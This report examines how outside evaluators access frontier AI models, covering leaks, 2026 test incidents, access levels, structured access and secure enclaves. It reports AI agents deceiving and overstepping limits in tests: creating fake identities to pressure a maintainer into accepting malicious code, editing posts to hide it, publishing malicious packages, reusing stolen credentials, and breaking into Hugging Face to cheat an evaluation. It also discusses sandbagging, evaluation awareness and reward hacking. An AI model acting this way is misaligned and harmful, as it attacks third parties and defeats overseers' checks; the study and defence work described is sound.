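Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome. The contractor's name is not public either, so it is hard to say what sort of evaluation this was. Many contract workers rate a model's answers for a developer, but their work is nothing like METR's, and a company that Anthropic hires for it is as much a supplier as an independent check.

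Even so, this is the closest recorded case to the danger that worries developers most. Unauthorized users ran a restricted model through an evaluator's login. They were still using it two days after Bloomberg's report, when Fortune published *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They could run the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

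David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos, which he reckoned meant thousands of people. He also said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too, but this is a guess that nothing public confirms.

### The tests that reached the real internet

The failures that came to light in July 2026 were different because models under test attacked real people and organisations.

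In one set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told agents to break into a simulated network, or "cyber range", and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do at their best, it switched off the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents access to the open internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

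Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though most of the trouble came from one agent's sustained effort to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

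The other tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. In these tests, the models were not meant to have internet access and were told in their prompts that they had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one exercise, the made-up target company happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and found and used credentials to operate it.

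Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same confusion over the name. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a separate exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

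None of this was a capability leak. Outsiders were attacked, but none of them obtained the model or any means of using or rebuilding it. In tests like these, the agent's software runs in the evaluator's environment and sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the open connection let the agent act on outside systems but did not expose the model's weights. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the company's incidents.

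A badly sealed test environment can still cause both sorts of failure, and one could lead to the other. In the AISI runs, an agent left a GitHub token, which works like a password, where the public could find it, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol picked it up and reused it in a separate run. If the agent had instead exposed the API key to its own model, strangers could have used a version of that model without its hacking filters. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep API keys out of the agent's environment, which prevents such a leak.

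### What the July incidents changed

AISI shut down its runs within about an hour of its security team's alert. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all its users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving a test internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Irregular cut off internet access and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain models, according to a source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI said it would review how it approves and monitors outside tests.

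Anthropic's changes went furthest, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision, and checks that the task can be solved.
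- Prompts state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens, and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

Most of these measures are meant to contain a model. Some should also help prevent theft, because an environment connected only to the model's API gives an intruder fewer ways in. But they would not have protected the METR researcher's personal server or the login that gave access to Mythos.

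The incidents also led Anthropic to pause outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, which it had resumed by the end of August. A pause of a few weeks is tolerable, but it would matter more just before a release, when the developer would have to delay the model or release it without the outside test.

### Leaks from employees, suppliers and customers

Evaluators have probably been a much smaller source of leaks than ordinary customers, if Anthropic is right that operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. No disclosed case involving an evaluator comes close to that number.

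Suppliers have caused trouble as well. The people who reached Mythos might not have guessed its address without the Mercor breach. Developers have also exposed information themselves. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the public first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in an open database. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in OpenAI's software let researchers move hidden reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

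Employees are the hardest group to compare, because a company can deal with a suspected leaker privately. Even when a dismissal becomes public, outsiders may not learn whether anything leaked or what it was. Developers do regard their own staff's access as a risk. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data.

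None of this shows that evaluators are safer than customers or staff, because there are far fewer evaluators and one would expect fewer incidents. Evaluators also use model versions that customers never see, and a single leak from an evaluator could matter more than thousands of saved answers from a public product.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The 2026 cases differ a great deal in how quickly anyone found out.

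| Failure | Time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's stolen key | About three weeks | METR, from a jump in usage |
| METR's exposed transcripts | Not published | An independent security researcher |
| Outsiders using Mythos | Up to three weeks | Bloomberg, from an unnamed source |
| AISI's tests | Up to three days | AISI's security team |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Up to seven months | Anthropic, from old transcripts |

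A fourth Anthropic incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, went undetected for seven months. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the break-ins on its own.

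These failures were easy to notice. Agents broke into websites, and a thief ran up a bill of $600,000. Someone who quietly copied an evaluator's saved transcripts, or read a training document and remembered it, would leave much less evidence. A rival state that got hold of a model would have strong reasons to keep it secret, unlike the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan.

Most of what is public also comes from the organisations involved. METR published its account because it thought the details would be useful to others, and made minor wording changes after showing a draft to some of the companies it works with. Even candid first accounts can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that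 it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Hurel and colleagues, who published before most of these cases came to light, warn of a gap between publicly identified risks and those that could exist.

None of the disclosed cases involves the theft of a closed frontier model's weights through an evaluator. This is mildly reassuring, but evaluators usually access such models through an API and hold no weights that could be stolen, so the absence of thefts is weak evidence of how well they would protect a copy. The sample is also small. Suppose evaluators had held weights for a combined 20 years without a theft. The true risk could still be as high as 14 per cent a year, because at that rate 20 years would pass without a theft about one time in twenty ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). This calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every theft.

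## How much access does a sound check need, and can it be given without handing over the model?

Some of a model's faults don't show up in its answers, so evaluators can't find everything wrong with it by querying it through an API. If they could, developers would never need to give them more access, and preventing leaks would mostly mean protecting keys and transcripts.

### The case against black-box audits

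*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of auditing a model only by sending prompts and studying the replies. At the time, outside audits of leading models consisted almost entirely of this. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) might be activated by a single odd phrase, and an auditor who never types that phrase won't find it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. And an auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

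Auditors who can work with a model's internals have better ways to search for prompts that make it misbehave. They can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use them to guide the search. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, working out the prompts on an open model, whose internals they could see, and then trying them on the closed ones.

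Access to a model's internals can also help an auditor rule out a fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users by adjusting its answers to their politics. From outside, the auditor can only test examples and find no pandering. With internal access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This example, from Casper and colleagues, is a little optimistic, because a large model very likely does represent users' politics, in which case the auditor learns only that pandering is possible.

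They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access, but most were academics.

### What evaluators have found since

Black-box access has improved since 2024. Some evaluators can now switch off the filters, query a version that doesn't refuse, and read the raw chain of thought. These changes address some of the complaints about black-box access without exposing the model's internals. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, comes from reading chains of thought.

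Reading them also showed evaluators that models often notice when they are being tested. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo Research said its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had found no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much more without substantial further experiments. METR had the same worry when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the model. Asked whether it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, METR answered "Uncertain", according to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

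Evaluators can't determine whether a model recognizes a test by asking the model. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question "Does this look like a test?" suggests to the model that it is being tested.

Deeper access has produced better evidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. The model took covert actions less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested. Removing such remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting them, in a comparison with a different baseline, lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, but the researchers did so without using its activations or weights.

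Other experiments needed access to the model's internals. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

These results support Casper and colleagues, with some reservations. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, so they show that someone should examine a model's internals, but the case for having outsiders do it rests on a separate argument about trust. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. The increase in misbehaviour was also modest, so examining the internals did more to show how reliable the earlier tests were than to expose a dangerous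 model. An internal pattern that usually accompanies test awareness might also sometimes mean something else. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on a task to earn a higher score, but Goodfire sells tools for reading models' internals.

Black-box access still does well at showing that a model can do something dangerous, as the AI Security Institute's July tests did by accident.

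### The three access levels and the EU standard

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, defined by what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, a version that doesn't refuse, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
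| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | Settings used in the product, a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves | Make-up of the training data, scaffolding design, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

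They designed the levels around the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. They must give the evaluators adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also weigh the security risk of this access and protect against it. The evaluators need proper information security and must agree to keep commercial secrets.

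Much therefore depends on what "appropriate" means. Under the Code, a developer can meet the standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order, and treat AL1 as the minimum.

That minimum may be too low. The Code also notes that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which on this mapping would often mean AL2. "Best practice" is also a weak standard because it is defined by what developers themselves accept as best, so an industry that gave evaluators little access would be lowering the standard it has to meet. Yet even AL1 is more than some evaluators have received. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had about a week, a quarter of the suggested time.

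Apollo Research wants EU guidelines to count access to activations, fine-tuning and raw reasoning as the state of the art for tests of whether people could lose control of a model. Charnock and colleagues place full activations one level higher, among experimental methods. They were describing what companies had done, based on public information, while Apollo was arguing for what companies should do. Both can cite the same list in the Code.

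### The least access that answers each question

"Frontier model evaluation" covers several tasks, and few of them need everything in AL3. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, gives the example of a researcher who may need only an application's inputs and outputs to check it for unlawful discrimination.

To show that a model has a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, good tools and enough time. One clear success is enough. A failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. The evaluator then benefits from being able to fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities. The access needed also depends on who might misuse the model. A commenter quoted by NTIA argued that auditors should be able to simulate what someone could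 do with stolen weights. Auditors could do much of this by fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers, without holding a copy.

Checking for hidden tendencies requires the most access. An evaluator looking for deception needs the raw chain of thought, preferably with the ability to edit it, and measurements of the activations. Earlier checkpoints may also help. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model (one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend) escapes detection only if it hides its actions well and its thinking is hard to read. A partly trained version might hide its actions less well or have thinking that is easier to read. Whether evaluators need checkpoints therefore depends on whether scheming is much easier to spot during training than at the end.

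To find a weak safeguard, the evaluator should attack the system that customers will use, then switch off its filters one at a time to see which ones stop the attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with scores, design details and known weaknesses. The testers don't need the main model's activations for this, though they may need fine-tuning access if customers will have it.

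Access to a model, however complete, can't show whether its developer kept its commitments about how the model would be trained and used. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues building frontier models. Two of them are that training never rewarded the model for subverting its developers and that no model tried to subvert them while the company was using it internally. An evaluator can check these two claims only against training records and logs of internal use.

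The timing of a check also matters. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of the model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

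### Structured access

None of these questions requires an evaluator to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues compare full white-box access with "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but only through an interface. An auditor with de facto access can use every technique they list except copying the model.

This is a form of structured access, which gives outsiders some use of a model without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues credit the idea to Shevlane's 2022 work and to a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager on the access that outside researchers need. Early versions were ordinary commercial features, such as OpenAI's API for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

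Evaluators want something more flexible. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor rehearses on a mock model. With ordinary security measures added, it could work like this:

1. The developer gives the evaluator a stand-in that has the same software interface as the real model but contains nothing secret.
2. The evaluator writes a test and debugs it on the stand-in.
3. The developer checks the program and runs it on the real model, on a machine with no internet connection.
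4. The agreed results go back to the evaluator, and everything else stays on the machine.

Take a test for evaluation awareness. The evaluator supplies several hundred prompts that look like tests and several hundred that look like real use. The developer's machine records the model's activations at one layer, a list of numbers $a$ for each token. It then fits a simple classifier, called a probe:

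$$s = v \cdot a + b$$

The machine fits the numbers $v$ and $b$ so that the score $s$ is high for the test-like prompts and low for the others. It can then score every transcript in the evaluation and return the averages. The evaluator learns which transcripts the model seems to have recognised as tests, without seeing any activations.

Fine-tuning can work similarly. The evaluator uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model in a sandbox (an isolated part of its system).

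Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and a record of who did what. Narrow permissions might have prevented the Claude Mythos incident, in which a contractor's login reportedly gave access to a model it should not have covered. Expiring keys would have helped METR less, because the thief still had access to the researcher's server and could have taken each new key. A spending cap would have been more useful.

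### Secure rooms and locked-down computers

Some work is too exploratory to do through an interface. A researcher studying an unfamiliar model may want to examine one thing, change the code and examine another, dozens of times a day. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose letting auditors do this in the kind of secure room that intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones, guards watch the door, and the walls block sound and radio signals. Inside, an auditor could have full access to the model.

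They were prompted partly by a leak in January 2024, when a large model from the French developer Mistral appeared online after the company had shared it with business partners. Mistral had handed over the model file itself, as Meta had with LLaMA.

They also suggest a cheaper option, a laptop with no USB ports, printer or video output that connects only to the developer's research system. The auditor can use the screen and keyboard but can't save anything. Someone could still point a camera at the screen, which is much harder in a guarded room.

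These measures work well for weights because the file is so large. An auditor copying by hand at 200 characters a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 28,000 years to finish a terabyte. But a useful account of a training method might fill only two pages, which an auditor could memorise. A secure room does little to protect know-how, so the developer still has to decide which documents to bring into it.

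Secure rooms also cost money and slow auditors down. Volkov and colleagues leave open whether auditors would lose 20 per cent of their productivity or 90 per cent. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred option but "currently unfeasible". By November 2026, the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included a secure on-site environment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators working inside a developer can have deeper access, under stronger security, than those working outside.

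### How much data should come out?

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the system. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte. The text from an evaluation is much smaller. If the model writes 500 tokens in each of the 500,000 exchanges in the earlier example, it produces 250 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 1 gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the weights.

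Raw activations are far bulkier. If the model has 100 layers, each with a width of 16,384, and stores each number in two bytes, then one token produces

$$100 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \approx 3.3 \text{ million bytes.}$$

At 3.3 megabytes per token, about 300,000 tokens fill a terabyte. That is roughly the length of two or three novels.

| What leaves the system | Size | Compared with the weights |
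|---|---|---|
| All the text from the evaluation | 1 GB | 0.1 per cent |
| Raw activations for every token | About 820 TB | 820 times as large |
| One probe score for every token | 0.5 GB | 0.05 per cent |
| Twenty average scores for each of the 5,000 transcripts | 200 KB | 0.00002 per cent |

A limit on outgoing data that is loose enough to let out the activations would not protect the weights. Even a thousandth of the activations is 0.8 terabytes, so a thief could send most of the model through the same channel without the volume of traffic looking abnormal. The limit can be very tight if the developer's machine computes the summaries and returns only those. A dishonest evaluator might write a program that hides pieces of the weights in its scores, but sending a terabyte at 200 kilobytes a day would take almost 14,000 years.

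The developer should leave a margin, because a thief could round each weight to half a byte and still have a useful model. The developer also has to check what the data contains. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but warn that some other outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let someone reconstruct more. They propose letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

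A volume limit does not stop distillation, which needs only the model's text. At 500 tokens each, the answers from all 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign would total about 58 gigabytes, or 6 per cent of the terabyte. The 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers collected from o1 would fit in 100 megabytes even at 5,000 tokens each. A limit low enough to block those 100 megabytes would also block an ordinary evaluation.

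The developer can reduce this risk by controlling where the transcripts go. For instance, evaluators could read the raw reasoning on the developer's system and take away only their scores and a few approved excerpts. This is inconvenient, but it protects the material a distiller would most want.

### Objections to interfaces that the developer runs

An evaluator who works through the developer's interface has to trust the developer, which could connect the evaluator to a better-behaved model than the one it plans to sell, or return doctored measurements. After release, the evaluator can send the public model the same prompts and compare the token probabilities, if the developer still provides them. But developers often change a model in the last weeks before release for honest reasons, so a mismatch would prove little. The evaluator can also ask the developer to load an open model into the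 interface, then run the same tools on its own copy of that model and compare the results. This would expose faulty tools, but not a developer that behaved honestly only during the check.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any tool the developer's own staff used to test the model, unless the company can show that evaluators don't need it. This makes cheating harder, because the company would have to maintain a good version of the tool for itself and a misleading one for outsiders. Secure enclaves might eventually let a chip confirm which model and code it ran, so evaluators wouldn't have to take the developer's word for it.

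The developer wants a log of what the evaluator did, in case someone steals a key or misuses a model without safeguards. But a full log contains the evaluator's tests, and a developer that has the tests can train its next model to pass them. Under the Code, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission.

One compromise is to record who connected, when, which tools they used and how much data came out, but not the prompts or answers. That would have been enough to catch the thief who used METR's key, but not someone who asked an unfiltered model for help with one cyberattack. To catch that kind of misuse, the developer could encrypt a full log, including prompts and answers, and give the decryption key to a third party, who would open the log only if there were signs of a breach.

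Fixed tools are a problem because methods for studying models change quickly. Apollo Research describes a recent technique, the natural language autoencoder, that turns a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of these explanations, even though the model had never mentioned being tested. An evaluator limited to a fixed set of older tools could not have tried this. The mock-model design avoids this limit by letting evaluators submit their own programs, but the developer then has to review each one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

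Reviewing programs also takes time. If the developer needs two days to check each version and the evaluator needs five versions to get the test working, reviews take up half of a 20-day evaluation. In a secure room, the evaluator could correct the program on the spot.

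## Can sealed hardware let an evaluator test a model it never sees?

A secure enclave could let an evaluator test a model without relying on the developer's interface or holding a copy of the weights. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area of a computer that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent servers with enclaves to customers who want to process private data on somebody else's computers.

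### How an enclave works

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. That includes the weights of any model running on it, because nobody can yet run a large model at a useful speed without decrypting its weights. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data whenever it writes to memory. It creates the key when the enclave starts, destroys it when the enclave stops, and never lets any software read it. The operator can still copy the memory but can't read the copy.

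This keeps the operator out, but a distant user still doesn't know which program is inside. It might be one that sends everything it receives to the operator. The machine therefore measures its software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. Each layer of software, from the startup code to the application, measures the next before passing control to it. One common way to combine the results is

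$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the code of layer $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $m_i$ is the measurement so far. A change to any layer changes every later value, so the user only has to check the last one.

The user gets the measurement through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature. The user sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs and returns a report containing that number, the measurement, and a new public key for encrypting messages to the enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the signature shows that it came from a genuine chip.

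The last step is to get the model into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this would work. (Pattern Labs is now Irregular, the company whose test environments were accidentally open to the internet.) The developer stores the model's weights encrypted, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. When an enclave requests the key, the service checks the enclave's attestation report. If the measurement matches an approved program, the service sends the key in a form that only that enclave can read.

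A thief may find the key service easier to attack than the enclave. If the service runs in an ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules and decrypt the weights directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline for the riskiest models, except when an approved enclave needs the key. A thief could also copy the encrypted file and wait years for a way to break the encryption.

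### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions for an unreleased model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure that would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs a single score.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented server.
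3. Each side requests its own attestation report and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Both sides approve the run. The program computes the score and sends it to whichever side they agreed should have it.
6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

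| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The program, the score, a hash identifying the model | The weights |
| Developer | The program, and the score if the two sides agreed to share it | The questions and the model's answers |
| Operator of the machine | How much data went in and out, and how long the run took | The contents |

The measurement is useful only to someone who knows which code produces it. Ideally, each side builds the program from the published source code and gets the same file, with the same hash. If only one side builds the program, that side could add a hidden function that copies the other's data, and the attestation report would still confirm that the altered program was running.

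The code itself may also be secret. A developer's software for running its model reveals much about the model's design, and an evaluator may not want to show how it grades answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid part of this problem by treating the architecture as encrypted data, along with the weights, so that the program is a generic loader anyone can read. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that can send data over a network, so the evaluator can approve code it can't read.

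### Four trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first of these trials in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclave for AI evaluation across two organisations. The H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) with enclave features. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype on ordinary processors, which they describe in *Attestable Audits* (2025).

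Two larger trials followed in 2026. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report tests on a platform from their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the tests. In August, Google announced the first trial on a closed commercial model, with the American nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as evaluators.

| Trial | Model | Hardware | Slowdown from the enclave |
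|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | One H100 | Under 5 per cent (NVIDIA's figure) |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | Four processor cores | About 10 per cent |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight H200 GPUs | About 7 per cent for ordinary use, 33 per cent when reading activations |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | One H100 | Under 5 per cent (NVIDIA's figure) |

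The OpenMined trial used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The organisers wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. This took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the computer to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable for most closed models.

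The Cambridge prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. It was far too slow for frontier evaluation, mostly because it had no GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of cores without an enclave and 202 on a GPU. At the enclave's speed, the 250 million tokens in the earlier example evaluation would take more than four years.

Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubled the cost again. The model also had to be compressed to fit in memory. Compression lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 52.6 per cent, and the compressed model scored almost the same, 51.4 per cent, inside the enclave.

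Tinfoil's numbers are more relevant to frontier models, though the company has a commercial interest in the results. Tinfoil explains that the GPU itself runs at nearly full speed in an enclave, and the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Normally the processor can start a whole sequence of operations with one instruction. The tool that copies out activations prevents this, so the two chips exchange many more messages.

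The tool is slow even without an enclave. In Tinfoil's detailed timings, which appear to be for another model, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Most of the delay came from reading the activations. Tinfoil thinks a redesigned tool could avoid some of this delay.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be practical for frontier models. If Tinfoil's figures are right, the amount of computing required is no longer the main obstacle for a model of 744 billion weights. But the largest models have a few trillion weights and would need several linked machines. OpenMined's team warned in 2024 that the timing of messages within such a cluster might reveal something about the model.

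### What Google's pilot protected

The Google trial was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is small and cheap, and by August 2026 it was well behind the frontier.

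The enclave released the model's encrypted answers rather than just a score, and AVERI decrypted and graded them itself. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method works but not how well the model performed.

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge several gaps. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the program because replacing it would have been too much work, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to keep its questions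 secret from Google.

The pilot also did less to prevent capability leaks than its description suggests. An ordinary test through an API would also have kept Google's weights on Google's servers. The enclave mainly kept the questions out of Google's training data. An enclave does more to protect the weights when the evaluator's own program works on the model's internals, as in the Tinfoil tests, or when the model must run on someone else's computer.

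### The attacks of 2025

Enclave hardware has had flaws for years. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 attack on AMD's enclaves that needed only software, and a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates. An attestation report shows which version of the chip's internal software is running, so users who check it can reject outdated versions.

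Three physical attacks published in 2025 are harder to deal with. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on machines with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 memory and the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory chip and its slot, and must also control the operating system. The equipment costs about $1,000, and estimates of the time needed range from three to about 15 minutes.

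TEE.fail exploited memory encryption that always scrambled the same data the same way. By watching for patterns, the researchers recovered secret keys, in some cases including the key that signs attestation reports. They also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. In an evaluation, the developer's key service would receive a report that looked valid and send the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it, and the developer would have no warning. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says researchers forged a report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurement was nonsensical.

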